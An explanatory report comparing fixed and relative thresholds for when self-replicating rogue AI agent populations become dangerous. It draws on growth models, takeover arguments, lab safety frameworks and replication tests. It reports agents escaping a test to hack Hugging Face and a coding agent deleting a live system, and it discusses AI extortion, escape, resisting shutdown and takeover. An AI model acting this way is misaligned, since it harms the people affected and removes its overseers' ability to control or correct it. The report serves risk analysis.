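# Absolute and relative thresholds for the danger of rogue AI populations

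## What the two kinds of threshold claim

A rogue AI population is a set of AI agents that run outside the control of any person or organisation and may copy themselves. An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that acts on a computer by itself, doing things such as writing and running code, sending messages and buying services. So far, such populations are known only from forecasts, models and laboratory tests. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, but they knew of no confirmed real-world incident against which to check their methods.

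An absolute threshold is a fixed level of capability or size at which a rogue AI population becomes dangerous, regardless of what anyone else has. It might be set at the point where the agents can give real help with a weapon of mass harm, or can do AI research without people. A relative threshold is a level of power compared with that of the defenders, meaning the governments, companies and other bodies, with their own AI systems, that would resist the population. By this measure, the same agents might be a grave danger if the defenders are weak but a minor one if they are strong.

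### What belongs to a rogue population

Headlines use the word "rogue" more loosely. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. Alan Woodward, an academic interviewed by Scientific American, denied that this was "really running amok". *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), a paper that models agents as ecologists model animals, reports that the agents had coordinated through a message board on OpenAI's internal infrastructure. They did harm outside the company, but OpenAI was running the test, so they were misbehaving agents with an operator rather than a population that nobody runs.

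Much of the literature calls both cases "loss of control". *The Missing Boundary* (2026) uses the term whenever an agent takes an action that its operator did not authorise, the action changes something observable, and no safeguard stops the change. An agent can meet that test without leaving its developer's machines. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish an agent that escapes and gathers resources for itself from one that an institution has legitimately installed and that exceeds its brief. They also describe an accident on the operator's own systems. In December 2025, a coding agent at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, was given a routine bug to fix but deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

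Measuring a population's size also requires defining its members. Crawley and Tanaka count active AI systems that can help to add more such systems. A controller and the subagents it directs count as one unit if they act as one system. Copied weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) don't count while they sit unused on a server. The population can grow by autonomous replication, in which an AI system obtains computers and runs working copies of itself on them without human help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts this as replication only if the copy is complete and functional, with the model's weights, application code and software environment. But growth does not require exact copies. Agents could also use stolen credentials to run further agents on a company's service, install a freely downloadable model on hacked machines, or recruit agents already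 running.

Some definitions include a motive. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) uses "rogue AI" only for systems that have escaped human control and are pursuing their own goals. This report's definition leaves out motive because defenders face the same problem whether the agents escaped or a person released them on purpose and can no longer steer or stop them.

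### Three outcomes that a threshold might mark

"Danger" can stand for quite different events, and a population could reach one of them without coming near the others.

A rogue AI population could become impossible to remove. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes a scenario in which agents are spread across many machines in many places, with "no single off switch" and no owner. This only requires the population to gain members at least as fast as defenders shut them down. How much harm the population does is a separate question, and its members might be no worse than cryptojackers, criminals who hijack other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

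A population could also become able to cause mass casualties, for example with an engineered pathogen. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey of the dangers of AI, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly 10% of the world's people but humanity can still recover, though one could reasonably set the threshold much lower. Agents need not survive for long to do this, since defenders might find and delete every copy a week after the pathogen's release and still be too late to prevent mass casualties.

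In a takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human resistance. Grey and Segerie class permanent disempowerment, like extinction, as an existential risk because neither leaves room for recovery. A takeover might in principle kill few people, but it requires the AI systems to overcome everyone who resists, and to keep doing so.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and plotted the 12 they judged concrete enough by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly; persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. An unremovable population of petty thieves would score high on persistence and low on severity, while a brief, lethal attack would score low on persistence and high on severity. The plot cannot show this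 difference because Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic cost for both axes, which puts all 12 scenarios on a single line. Their most severe category is human extinction, and they set disempowerment aside as too uncertain, so a takeover that leaves people alive has no clear place on the plot.

Official definitions differ for the same reason. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Under the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment of the risks of general-purpose AI, systems must operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding system that wiped a company's database against explicit instructions. This meets the European definition but not the report's, because control was easy to regain.

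People who disagree about thresholds are often talking about different outcomes. Suppose one person says that a rogue population is dangerous as soon as its agents can design a pathogen, and another says that a population with a thousandth of the world's computing power could never win a war against the rest. They could both be right, because the first is talking about mass casualties and the second about takeover. They disagree only if they give different answers about the same outcome.

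### The two rules

Let c be the capability of one copy of the agent, on some agreed scale, and let c* be a fixed point on that scale. Under the usual form of the absolute rule, danger begins when c reaches c*. The rule comes from the idea of dangerous capabilities, which *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* describes as abilities that suggest a capacity to cause great harm. Because the rule doesn't take defenders into account, a laboratory can apply it to a single model without knowing what capabilities anyone else has.

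Under the relative rule, danger begins when the rogue population's share of total power, R/(R+D), reaches a fixed value s*, where R is the rogue population's power and D is the defenders' power. The value of s* need not be one half, and it could be far lower if attacking is easier than defending. For example, if s* is 0.1, danger begins when the population has one ninth of the defenders' power. Power here stands for some mixture of computing power, wealth and skilled labour, and the rule is not definite until someone specifies that mixture.

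Both rules need a separate threshold value for each outcome. Both also set a sharp cutoff, though the danger presumably changes gradually. In the relative rule, formulas for each side's chance of winning can replace the cutoff.

### A case in which the rules disagree

Compute, the processing power of the chips that AI systems run on, is the easiest stand-in for power. Training a model takes compute, and so does running each copy of it, so a population with twice the compute can run about twice as many copies of the same model. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a widely used AI processor) that would do the same work.

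In an invented example, a rogue population has 100,000 of the world's 10 million H100-equivalents, or 1%, and defenders are generously assumed to control all the rest. Over the next year, the population's compute doubles to 200,000 H100-equivalents, while world AI compute grows 2.5-fold to 25 million. The population's share therefore falls by 20%, from 1% to 0.8%.

By a fixed threshold of 150,000 H100-equivalents, the population is now dangerous, but by a relative threshold of 5% of the world's compute, it is further from danger than it was a year ago. Both results are arithmetically correct. The population's share rises only if its compute grows by a larger factor than the world's, and its compute doubled while the world's grew by a factor of 2.5.

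The verdict under the relative threshold would change if the population kept doubling every year while the world's growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year. The population's share would then rise by a third annually and pass 5% in the seventh year.

A similar divergence appears in the quality of the AI. Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, and a system's frontier lag is how many months it trails them by. A rogue population might well lag behind the frontier. Bollinger and colleagues point out that frontier-level reasoning runs through a small number of cloud providers. Agents that can't get past those providers or steal the weights have to use models that anyone can download.

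Suppose the population runs on downloadable models that stay 12 months behind the frontier. Its capability keeps rising, and it reaches any fixed threshold c* a year after the frontier did, even though its position relative to the frontier hasn't changed. Now suppose the population is stuck with one stolen model, so its capability stays constant while its lag grows by a month every month. If that model had already passed c*, the population remains dangerous permanently under the absolute rule, but under the relative rule the danger fades, provided that defenders actually use the newer systems.

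### Capability and scale

Capability, meaning what one copy can do, and scale, meaning how many copies run, both change in these examples. More chips increase scale without changing capability, while a better model increases capability, perhaps at the same scale. In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario on the AI Alignment Forum, both rise at once. About 100,000 rogue instances become about a million after a stronger model leaks and replaces most of the old ones. Of the early instances, 70% try to earn income and only 3% have destructive aims, so the total number of instances would overstate the combined power of those pursuing any one goal.

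People usually apply the absolute rule to capability and the relative rule to scale, but each quantity can have a threshold of either kind, as these hypothetical examples show.

| | Fixed threshold | Relative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | One copy can guide a novice through making a pathogen | The population's best model trails the frontier by less than six months |
| Scale | A million copies run at once | The copies use 5% of the world's AI compute |

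People in this debate often compare the top left cell with the bottom right one, which changes two things at once. Many warnings also mention both quantities without specifying how much of each is needed. For example, *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) treats rogue AI as a possible new class of threat actor once abilities such as deception, persuasion and self-replication are "combined and scaled".

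Crawley and Tanaka's model shows how the two quantities interact, at least for growth. In each round, the agents try to obtain computers and start more agents. An attempt succeeds with probability p, and success adds κ new agents for every existing one. The population also loses a fraction μ of its members to shutdowns, expired credentials and exhausted budgets. With N agents, the expected change per round is N(κp − μ), which is positive only when p is greater than μ/κ. If every agent works alone, p depends only on what a single agent can do, so the model has a capability threshold but no population threshold. Ten thousand agents below that capability threshold shrink at the same proportional rate as ten.

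If the agents pool their work, p rises with N, so there is also a threshold in the number of agents. In one illustration, a joint attempt by 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, but the population needs a 20% success rate to grow. The chance of failure falls slowly as the group gets larger, and at about 463 agents the population starts to grow on its own, even though no individual agent has become more capable. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would have seen the population decline. If each agent is more capable, fewer are needed for growth.

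Crawley and Tanaka call growth beyond this point "takeoff". The term concerns whether defenders can remove a population, and does not imply mass casualties or takeover. They present the model as a toy theory, and assume that the supply of computers never runs short and that larger groups are no easier to detect. OpenAI's published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16, so the figure of 463 is an illustration, not an estimate.

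The number of agents at which a population can sustain itself, N*, is also fixed only for a given strength of defence. The formula is N* = 16 × (0.90 / 0.80)^(1/0.035), where 0.90 is the failure rate of the 16 agents, 0.80 is 1 − μ/κ, and 0.035 measures how much the agents gain from working together. If the defenders remove agents a quarter faster, μ/κ rises from 0.20 to 0.25 and the formula gives about 2,900 agents. The threshold for agents working alone also depends on the strength of defence, because it too includes μ.

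## The case for a fixed capability threshold

Some kinds of harm may not depend on how much the attacker owns. If five people with rented equipment could start a pandemic that killed a billion others, their tiny share of the world's wealth would not make them less dangerous. Supporters of an absolute threshold apply this reasoning to rogue AI populations that can help make weapons capable of mass harm. They argue separately that a small population skilled at AI research might be able to grow into a large one.

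### The "easy nukes" argument

The argument about weapons comes from a thought experiment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019). The physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom supposes that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough to make a nuclear bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons.

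In this version of history, Szilard can't keep the discovery secret. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret further. If the government bans nuclear physics, the physicists who lose their jobs try to guess the reason and some succeed, while scientists abroad make the same discovery independently. Confiscating the materials is hardly easier, since glass, metal and batteries are everywhere, and eventually a great many people can build a bomb.

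A large enough population will include a few people who would choose almost any given act, however cruel or self-defeating, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation, even if doing so would badly harm them, the "apocalyptic residual". If each of n people who can build the weapon has an independent chance q of using it, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − q)^n. To illustrate with invented numbers, if q is one in a million, this chance is 63% for a million people and more than 99% for five million. Even if the motive is rare, someone is nearly certain to use the weapon once enough people can build it.

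None of these steps involves comparing the attackers' resources with those of the police or the army. Bostrom's general hypothesis is that, at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world changes drastically, for example by adopting far more intensive surveillance or much stronger global governance. He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as 15% of the world's people dying, or world GDP falling by more than half for over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post on an early version of the paper, Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way.

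How easy a weapon must be to make before it threatens civilisation depends on how much damage it does. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to make one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. He doubts that this would count as a vulnerability of civilisation, because most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend the year making a biological agent that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. He notes that the terrorist groups Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and thinks they would probably have used them.

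The absolute threshold for a rogue AI population would then be the point at which the agents can complete a task of this second kind. But their motives may not vary as people's do. Copies of one model probably share most of their dispositions, so a million copies might behave more like one person than like a million independent people, in which case the formula above would exaggerate the danger from their numbers. Copies with different instructions could still differ. In the Rogue Replication scenario, the destructive 3% of early instances would number about 3,000, and only one group among them would need to succeed if the weapon works after a single release.

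Bostrom also allows that a vulnerability can close once new technology makes it reasonably affordable to prevent the damage. His argument therefore supports only the claim that defenders aren't safe merely because they are much richer than the attacker, and not the claim that the threshold is permanent.

### From a design to a weapon

Turning a design into a weapon requires someone to obtain the materials, work in a laboratory and release the product, and a rogue AI population has no bodies with which to do this. Such physical barriers can matter a great deal. The difficulty of obtaining plutonium and enriched uranium protected the world long after physicists had worked out how a nuclear bomb functions. Similarly, a population of agents might know more virology than any human expert and still be unable to culture a virus.

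The usual reply is that agents could pay or trick people into doing the physical work, or advise a group that already wants to do it. The threshold would then be based on uplift, or how much an AI system raises an actor's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available tools. Some developers already set thresholds this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that a model crosses if it enables a non-expert to synthesise a viable pandemic agent.

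It is uncertain whether AI has brought small groups close to such weapons. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, three researchers who work with Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote in November 2025 that AI was reducing the talent, materials and time needed to create potent threats. They saw early signs that small groups could use it to work towards pandemic-class pathogens. They did not think AI had yet enabled such groups to seriously threaten the survival of a society or nation, but warned that this might reflect only the current state of the technology.

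One example of falling costs comes from codebreaking. Six mathematicians paid $20,000 a month each might come up with one promising idea a year for factoring large numbers, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars, so using them makes sense even if each idea has a tiny chance of working. This method works only when ideas can be tested quickly and cheaply. A computer can test a factoring algorithm almost immediately, but finding out how a pathogen behaves takes slow laboratory work, so the cost of biological weapons may not fall nearly as fast.

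Defenders can also make the physical steps harder. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that people would no longer buy their own machines. An agent would then have to get past those companies' checks, so it would need more skill to be dangerous. The threshold is therefore fixed only for a given set of controls. The Los Alamos researchers point to governments' deep reluctance to spend money on threats that might never materialise, so such controls may be hard to bring about.

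### Dependence on human industry

A rogue population runs on chips and electricity that people produce. If it killed everyone, it would soon lose its hardware, so an AI with long-term goals has a reason to keep human industry going. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) discusses the objection that wiping out humanity would be a "murder-suicide".

One answer is that the AI could wait a few decades, until people had built enough robots and chips for it to manage alone. Byrnes thinks it wouldn't need to wait. He expects future AI to be so efficient that existing chips could run hundreds of millions of human-level copies, and he thinks these could rebuild an industrial economy after very little preparation. If AI continues to need large data centres, with staff and spare parts, the objection still largely holds.

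The objection applies mainly to extinction. A pandemic could kill 15% of the world's people and leave most power stations running, so an AI that depends on human industry might still survive an attack that meets Bostrom's definition of devastation.

An AI that expects defenders to delete it also has less reason to be careful. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such an AI might reasonably prefer a small chance of takeover to certain defeat. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that a model due for replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance. The Los Alamos researchers worry that a rogue AI might be impossible to deter because its motives would differ from those of the states and groups that defence planners usually consider.

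A population could also profit from a weapon without using it. Bostrom includes extortion among the motives for mass destruction, and Byrnes mentions an AI that threatens people with a bioweapon. The agents might demand money, compute or a promise that nobody will shut them down. Extortion only requires governments to believe that the agents have the weapon and might use it, so a population could succeed by bluffing before it reached the real capability threshold.

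Some of these threats are less believable if the AI depends on human industry, because carrying them out would harm the AI too. A threat to release something that kills thousands would be more credible than a threat to kill everyone, particularly after a demonstration. Making a demand would also reveal the agents to defenders and give governments a strong reason to look for them. But if governments comply, any compute or money they hand over increases the population's share of world resources. A population that began with one dangerous capability could therefore gain the kind of power that the relative rule measures.

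### Autonomous research

AI research offers a different route to power. If the agents can do this research without people, they could design a successor that is better at it, which could then design a better one still. They could also find ways to run the same model on less compute, and so run more copies without obtaining more chips.

In the earlier invented example, the world had 10 million H100-equivalents. Suppose a rogue population starts with 1,000 of them, or 0.01%, and every two months its research doubles the work each chip can do. After 20 months, its chips do as much work as about a million would have done at the start. If everyone else's efficiency stood still, the population would have about 9% of the world's effective compute. Its share would stay at 0.01% if everyone else made the same gains. The argument for a fixed threshold therefore depends on the agents improving faster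 than everyone else, at least for a while, or keeping their discoveries secret. If they do, the population's research skill would be a much better predictor of its future power than its present size.

The size of a rogue population matters more if reaching superintelligence takes a lot of research. Byrnes guesses that 0 to 30 person-years of work would turn the first impressive version of a new kind of AI into superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially all fields. He contrasts this with the AI 2027 scenario, where the same step takes millions of person-years. A rogue population of 1,000 copies, each working as fast as a person and dividing the work perfectly, would finish 30 person-years of research in 11 days, but would need a thousand years to finish a million person-years. If Byrnes is right, even a small population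 would be dangerous once it had the skill. With the higher figure, a population would also need an enormous number of copies to be dangerous.

His estimate concerns a type of AI that does not yet exist. Byrnes does not expect large language models, which power current chatbots and most agents, ever to become superintelligent. He expects someone to discover a more powerful learning method like the one in the human brain. He cites the brain as evidence that such a method exists. Its basic design fits into a fairly small genome and has let people invent everything from farming to rockets without a redesign for each task.

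The argument also depends on an assumption about compute, and Byrnes makes a very strong one. He thinks that training a human-level system of this type from scratch would take "frighteningly little" compute, roughly what one gaming graphics card provides. That is at least a thousand times less than developers used to train language models in 2022. In practice he expects researchers to use about ten H100 chips, which would be one millionth of the total in the invented example. No plausible relative threshold for compute would be that low. Byrnes presents the figure as a guess based on his view of how the brain computes, and doesn't defend it in the essay.

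An obvious objection is that research stalls without compute, because researchers have to train models to find out which ideas work. In a comment under the essay, a critic argued that a weaker, less efficient version of any new method would come first, and that developers would run it on large clusters and combine it with language models. The critic expects someone to use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

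Byrnes had asked what could slow progress at that stage and said he could not see any candidate. The critic suggested that early versions might need a thousand times as much compute as the human brain to match top experts, and that closing that gap would take time. Until then, progress would depend on how quickly people could assemble or manufacture chips.

The two also disagree about AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go without studying human games. Byrnes uses it to argue that a system that reaches human level can easily surpass it. The critic estimated that multiplying the program's compute by ten improved its play by two to four standard deviations of human skill. Going from a skilled human, two standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman level at 7.5 would then take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI that matches top humans in general, the critic expects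 only 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. At that rate, the full increase of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

Small laboratories could perhaps manage a thirtyfold increase, but few organisations could manage a 40,000-fold one. The human brain shows that an efficient method is possible, but not how many experiments it would take to find one. A rogue population that already had such a method might therefore become dangerous with very few chips. A population running on language models would first have to find the method, probably with far less compute than the leading laboratories have. That advantage of the leading laboratories is central to the case for a relative threshold.

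### Whether one agent could be enough

In the most extreme version of the fixed-threshold view, humanity could lose control because one person released a single sufficiently capable agent without safeguards.

Crawley and Tanaka's model gives some support to a fixed threshold for agents that work alone. The growth rate is κp − μ, successful additions minus losses, so a population that starts at size N(0) has an expected size of N(0) × e^((κp − μ)t) after t rounds. If κ is 1, p is 0.3 and μ is 0.2, one agent is expected to become a million after about 138 rounds, and a thousand agents after about 69. A larger starting population reaches a given size sooner, but its size doesn't determine whether it grows.

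This is an average, which is misleading for very small populations. With these values, a lone agent has a 20% chance of being lost in the first round, and if that happens before it adds any others, the population dies out. A single release may therefore fail even above the threshold, but this chance of failure gives less protection the more often people release such agents.

Growth is only the first of the three outcomes, and a million agents may still be unable to overcome human resistance. Byrnes's argument for takeover relies on "free energy", his term for opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet used or blocked. Examples include insecure chips, untapped business ideas and people who are easy to manipulate. A far more intelligent AI would find many opportunities that people and weaker AIs had missed. The first chips it stole would help it steal more, and it might soon have a decisive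 strategic advantage, meaning it could crush or co-opt all its competitors by itself.

The agent in this argument wins because it is much more capable than everyone else's AI, and Byrnes expects that gap to open so quickly, in two years or less, that defenders have no time to catch up. If defenders had systems of the same quality, they could find and use the same opportunities first. He has shown that an agent with very little compute could win if its lead in capability were large enough. That condition resembles the relative threshold for capability, except that the rogue population is ahead of the frontier instead of behind it. It does not set a fixed threshold for either scale or capability.

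Other arguments for the danger of takeover don't need such a lead. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could still win if they came to outnumber people and have more resources. Such a population would have to grow very large before it was dangerous.

### Defenders with AI of their own

Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that defenders may lose even if their own AI is just as capable as the hostile AI. He expects powerful, well-meaning AGIs (artificial general intelligences, which can do roughly any intellectual work that people can) to fail against hostile ones in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, and people may not trust even a well-meaning AI enough to let it act freely. The well-meaning AIs may also lack resources, and they may have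 to prevent anyone from building hostile ones.

Explosions illustrate the imbalance between attack and defence because they are harder to stop than to set off, as Seth Herd points out in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* The law may also restrain defenders. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that an AI that follows its owners' wishes would have to obey the law, because its owners would be liable if it didn't. For instance, it might not be allowed to break into thousands of private computers to delete a rogue population's copies. Governments could authorise this, but they would need to do so quickly.

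Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or more resilient societies would be enough. The other options he considers are preventing everyone from building AGI (by force if necessary), relying on friendly AGIs that people can't correct or shut down, and building enormous defences after a catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to carry out any of these successfully.

The second option has another problem. Byrnes, in *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, distinguishes helper AIs, which do what people want, from autonomous AIs, which do whatever they think best. He is "pretty strongly pessimistic" that people with helpers could defend themselves against an autonomous AI that seeks power ruthlessly. Good autonomous AIs would be a better match for it, because they too could develop technology and copy themselves without waiting for human decisions. But nobody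 would control these defenders, so even if they were benevolent, they would meet the definition of a rogue AI population.

Byrnes adds that he is not an expert on this question, that reasonable people can disagree and that he has seen little work on it. His argument more directly supports a lower relative threshold than a fixed one. If attack is easier than defence, or defenders can't make full use of their AI, then a rogue population can win with a smaller share of total power. That lowers the relative threshold s*, perhaps from 10% to 0.1%, but the population's share still matters in practice unless s* is so low that any population able to survive would exceed it.

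### Testing before release

A fixed threshold is also more practical, because a laboratory can test a model's capabilities before releasing it, whereas nobody can measure a rogue population's share of world compute until the population exists. The public traces that Bollinger and colleagues look for appear only after agents have begun to act. Analysts could estimate in advance how much compute escaped agents might obtain, but that would be a forecast about the security of other people's computers, which is much harder to check than a test result.

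However, tests can miss dangerous capabilities. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* describes capability testing as a cornerstone of evaluating AI for extreme risks, but warns that such capabilities can arise unpredictably and undetected, possibly after release. The paper would count access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself, partly because it could help an agent pay for computers. A model that passed its test without a digital wallet might fail with one. Byrnes raises a related problem for AI that keeps learning, which might not understand something during the test but work it out later. A laboratory can't retest a system once it has escaped.

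Results from testing a few agents may also not hold for many. Crawley and Tanaka therefore propose "ecological red teaming", in which developers run increasingly large groups of agents in controlled environments, measure how the groups' hacking ability grows, and estimate the size at which a population could sustain itself. Developers would have to repeat this for every new generation of models. The groups would need to be large, since OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on an unsolved mathematics problem. The test could also go wrong, as an OpenAI test did in the Hugging Face incident.

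Even a good test measures capability against particular obstacles. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* divides the risk of self-replication into the agent's capability, the cause of the loss of control, and the environment, which includes access controls and security. Grey and Segerie found in 2025 that models' remaining weaknesses in autonomous replication included passing identity checks and getting past realistic security measures. If cloud companies and banks make those checks stricter, a model that could replicate last year may fail this year without having changed. Laboratories can keep the obstacles constant to compare successive models, but they then have to update the test whenever real security changes.

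Passing a threshold also doesn't show how large the risk is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one company's framework 0% on quantifying its risk tolerance, because its capability thresholds came with no probabilities. A test might show that an agent can help a novice make a pathogen, but the probability that someone then causes a pandemic also depends on how many people have access to the agent, how closely suppliers check their customers and how quickly health authorities respond. Estimating that probability therefore requires assumptions about the defenders.

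## What has happened as AI systems reached fixed thresholds

Several AI developers use absolute thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Some of their models have now reached these thresholds, which gives us some early evidence for assessing the fixed-threshold view. Autonomous replication is the most useful case because researchers have tested it repeatedly since 2024.

### Thresholds for weapons, hacking and AI research

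OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that lists dangerous capabilities and the precautions the company will take if a model has them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models at the High level, and even during development for models at the Critical level.

For biological and chemical weapons, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can run the whole production process through laboratory equipment without human help. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy similarly has one threshold, CB-1, for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and another, CB-2, for novel ones. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has one level for such weapons, which a model reaches if its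 help to people with low to medium resources would cause additional harm on a severe scale.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. Google DeepMind again considers whether the model's help would cause additional severe harm. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic monitored hacking ability but set no formal threshold for it.

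OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research is full automation of that research. One sign would be a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's equivalent is a model that can replace, at about the same cost, any Google team working to improve AI. The worry behind both thresholds is the self-improvement loop described in the previous section. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, OpenAI warned in its first framework in 2023 that a burst of gains from such a loop could "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react".

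On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and that only a small group of testers would have access to its full hacking abilities. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month and placed it at CB-1 but not CB-2. No developer has yet claimed that a model fully automates AI research.

A company may announce a safety level for a model before anyone has shown that the model has the relevant capability. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI first applied their stronger biological safeguards, Anthropic to Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI to ChatGPT agent, because they could no longer rule out that these models would give dangerous help. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the announcements poor evidence of when the danger began.

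### What the frameworks compare

Thresholds based on uplift are not fully absolute, because they depend heavily on the baseline chosen. OpenAI compares the help its models give a novice with what the novice could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. To use invented figures, a novice might have a 1% chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2021, a 5% chance with a model that anyone can download today, and a 6% chance with a company's new model. The new model's uplift is five percentage points by the 2021 baseline and only one by today's. A company that kept updating its baseline could find that each new model added very little, while the total risk kept rising.

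Some frameworks also have a marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer weaken its safeguards if a rival has already released a comparably dangerous system without them. OpenAI can use its clause only if it confirms that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledges the adjustment, judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic would by then be adding little to the danger.

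In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. By June, according to James in *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*, it was saying it would slow down or pause only if rival laboratories at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic argued that one company halting alone would only change who was in the lead.

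All of these compare a developer's model with other tools, or the developer with its rivals, whereas a relative threshold compares a rogue AI population with its defenders. The two kinds of comparison can lead to opposite conclusions. If a rival's unprotected model escapes and spreads, the rogue population's share of total power rises, but a marginal-risk clause might allow other developers to relax their safeguards at the same time.

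### How replication lost its place

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each once had a threshold for replication. OpenAI's first framework listed self-replication with minimal human instruction as a critical risk of model autonomy. Google DeepMind's framework, published in May 2024, described a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Anthropic's policy made replication a trigger for ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, which are graded sets of safeguards.

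Anthropic's early wording defined the first signs of this ability as a 50% success rate across a list of tasks. One critic pointed out that a model that failed the tasks would then lack the ability by definition, even if the testers had not found the right way to bring it out. The critic wanted the policy to describe the ability first and treat the tasks as evidence for it.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a May 2026 paper by the AI safety group Palisade Research, describes how Anthropic later changed its treatment of replication. In 2024, Anthropic reclassified replication as a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3. If a model could do a range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, it would reach the checkpoint and Anthropic would evaluate it further. AI research became the threshold for stronger safeguards. The 2026 version of the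 policy drops replication from the ASL-3 thresholds.

OpenAI moved replication from its tracked categories to its research categories in 2025, so replication no longer affects whether a model can be released. OpenAI generally puts a capability in the research group when it could cause severe harm but does not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. For instance, a tracked risk must be measurable, and it must be new, meaning that people could not already cause the same harm with older tools. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has no replication level either.

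Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic concluded that replication was harmless. Anthropic judged that the ability to replicate does not on its own justify ASL-3 safeguards, which is reasonable if the concern is mass casualties. That judgement is less reassuring about a population that nobody can remove, since replication is most of what such a population needs. Anthropic also removed the last trace of the threshold at an awkward time, in February 2026, the month it released Claude Opus 4.6. That model later did far better than its predecessors in Palisade's replication tests.

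### Tests of copying

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the first widely reported experiments. They gave a model access to a computer's command line and told it to replicate itself. It had to work out which files it consisted of, copy them, and start a second working instance on the same machine or a connected one. Živě.cz's *AI se umí zduplikovat!* gives success rates of 50% for a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta and 90% for a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. (The number of parameters, or weights, is a rough measure of a model's size.) In one failed attempt, the model shut itself down by restarting the computer to try to fix a fault.

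In a second Fudan study, published in 2025, a 32-billion-parameter model copied itself successfully 70% of the time. The agents in these experiments already had access to the machine they copied themselves to, and nobody was trying to stop them. The experiments showed that fairly small models could already do the ordinary system administration needed to move a model from one place to another, but not that a model could obtain a computer or keep it.

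In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover four abilities: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of the developer's systems, setting up a copy on new computers, and staying there for a long time. They tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models managed many components of it and were improving quickly.

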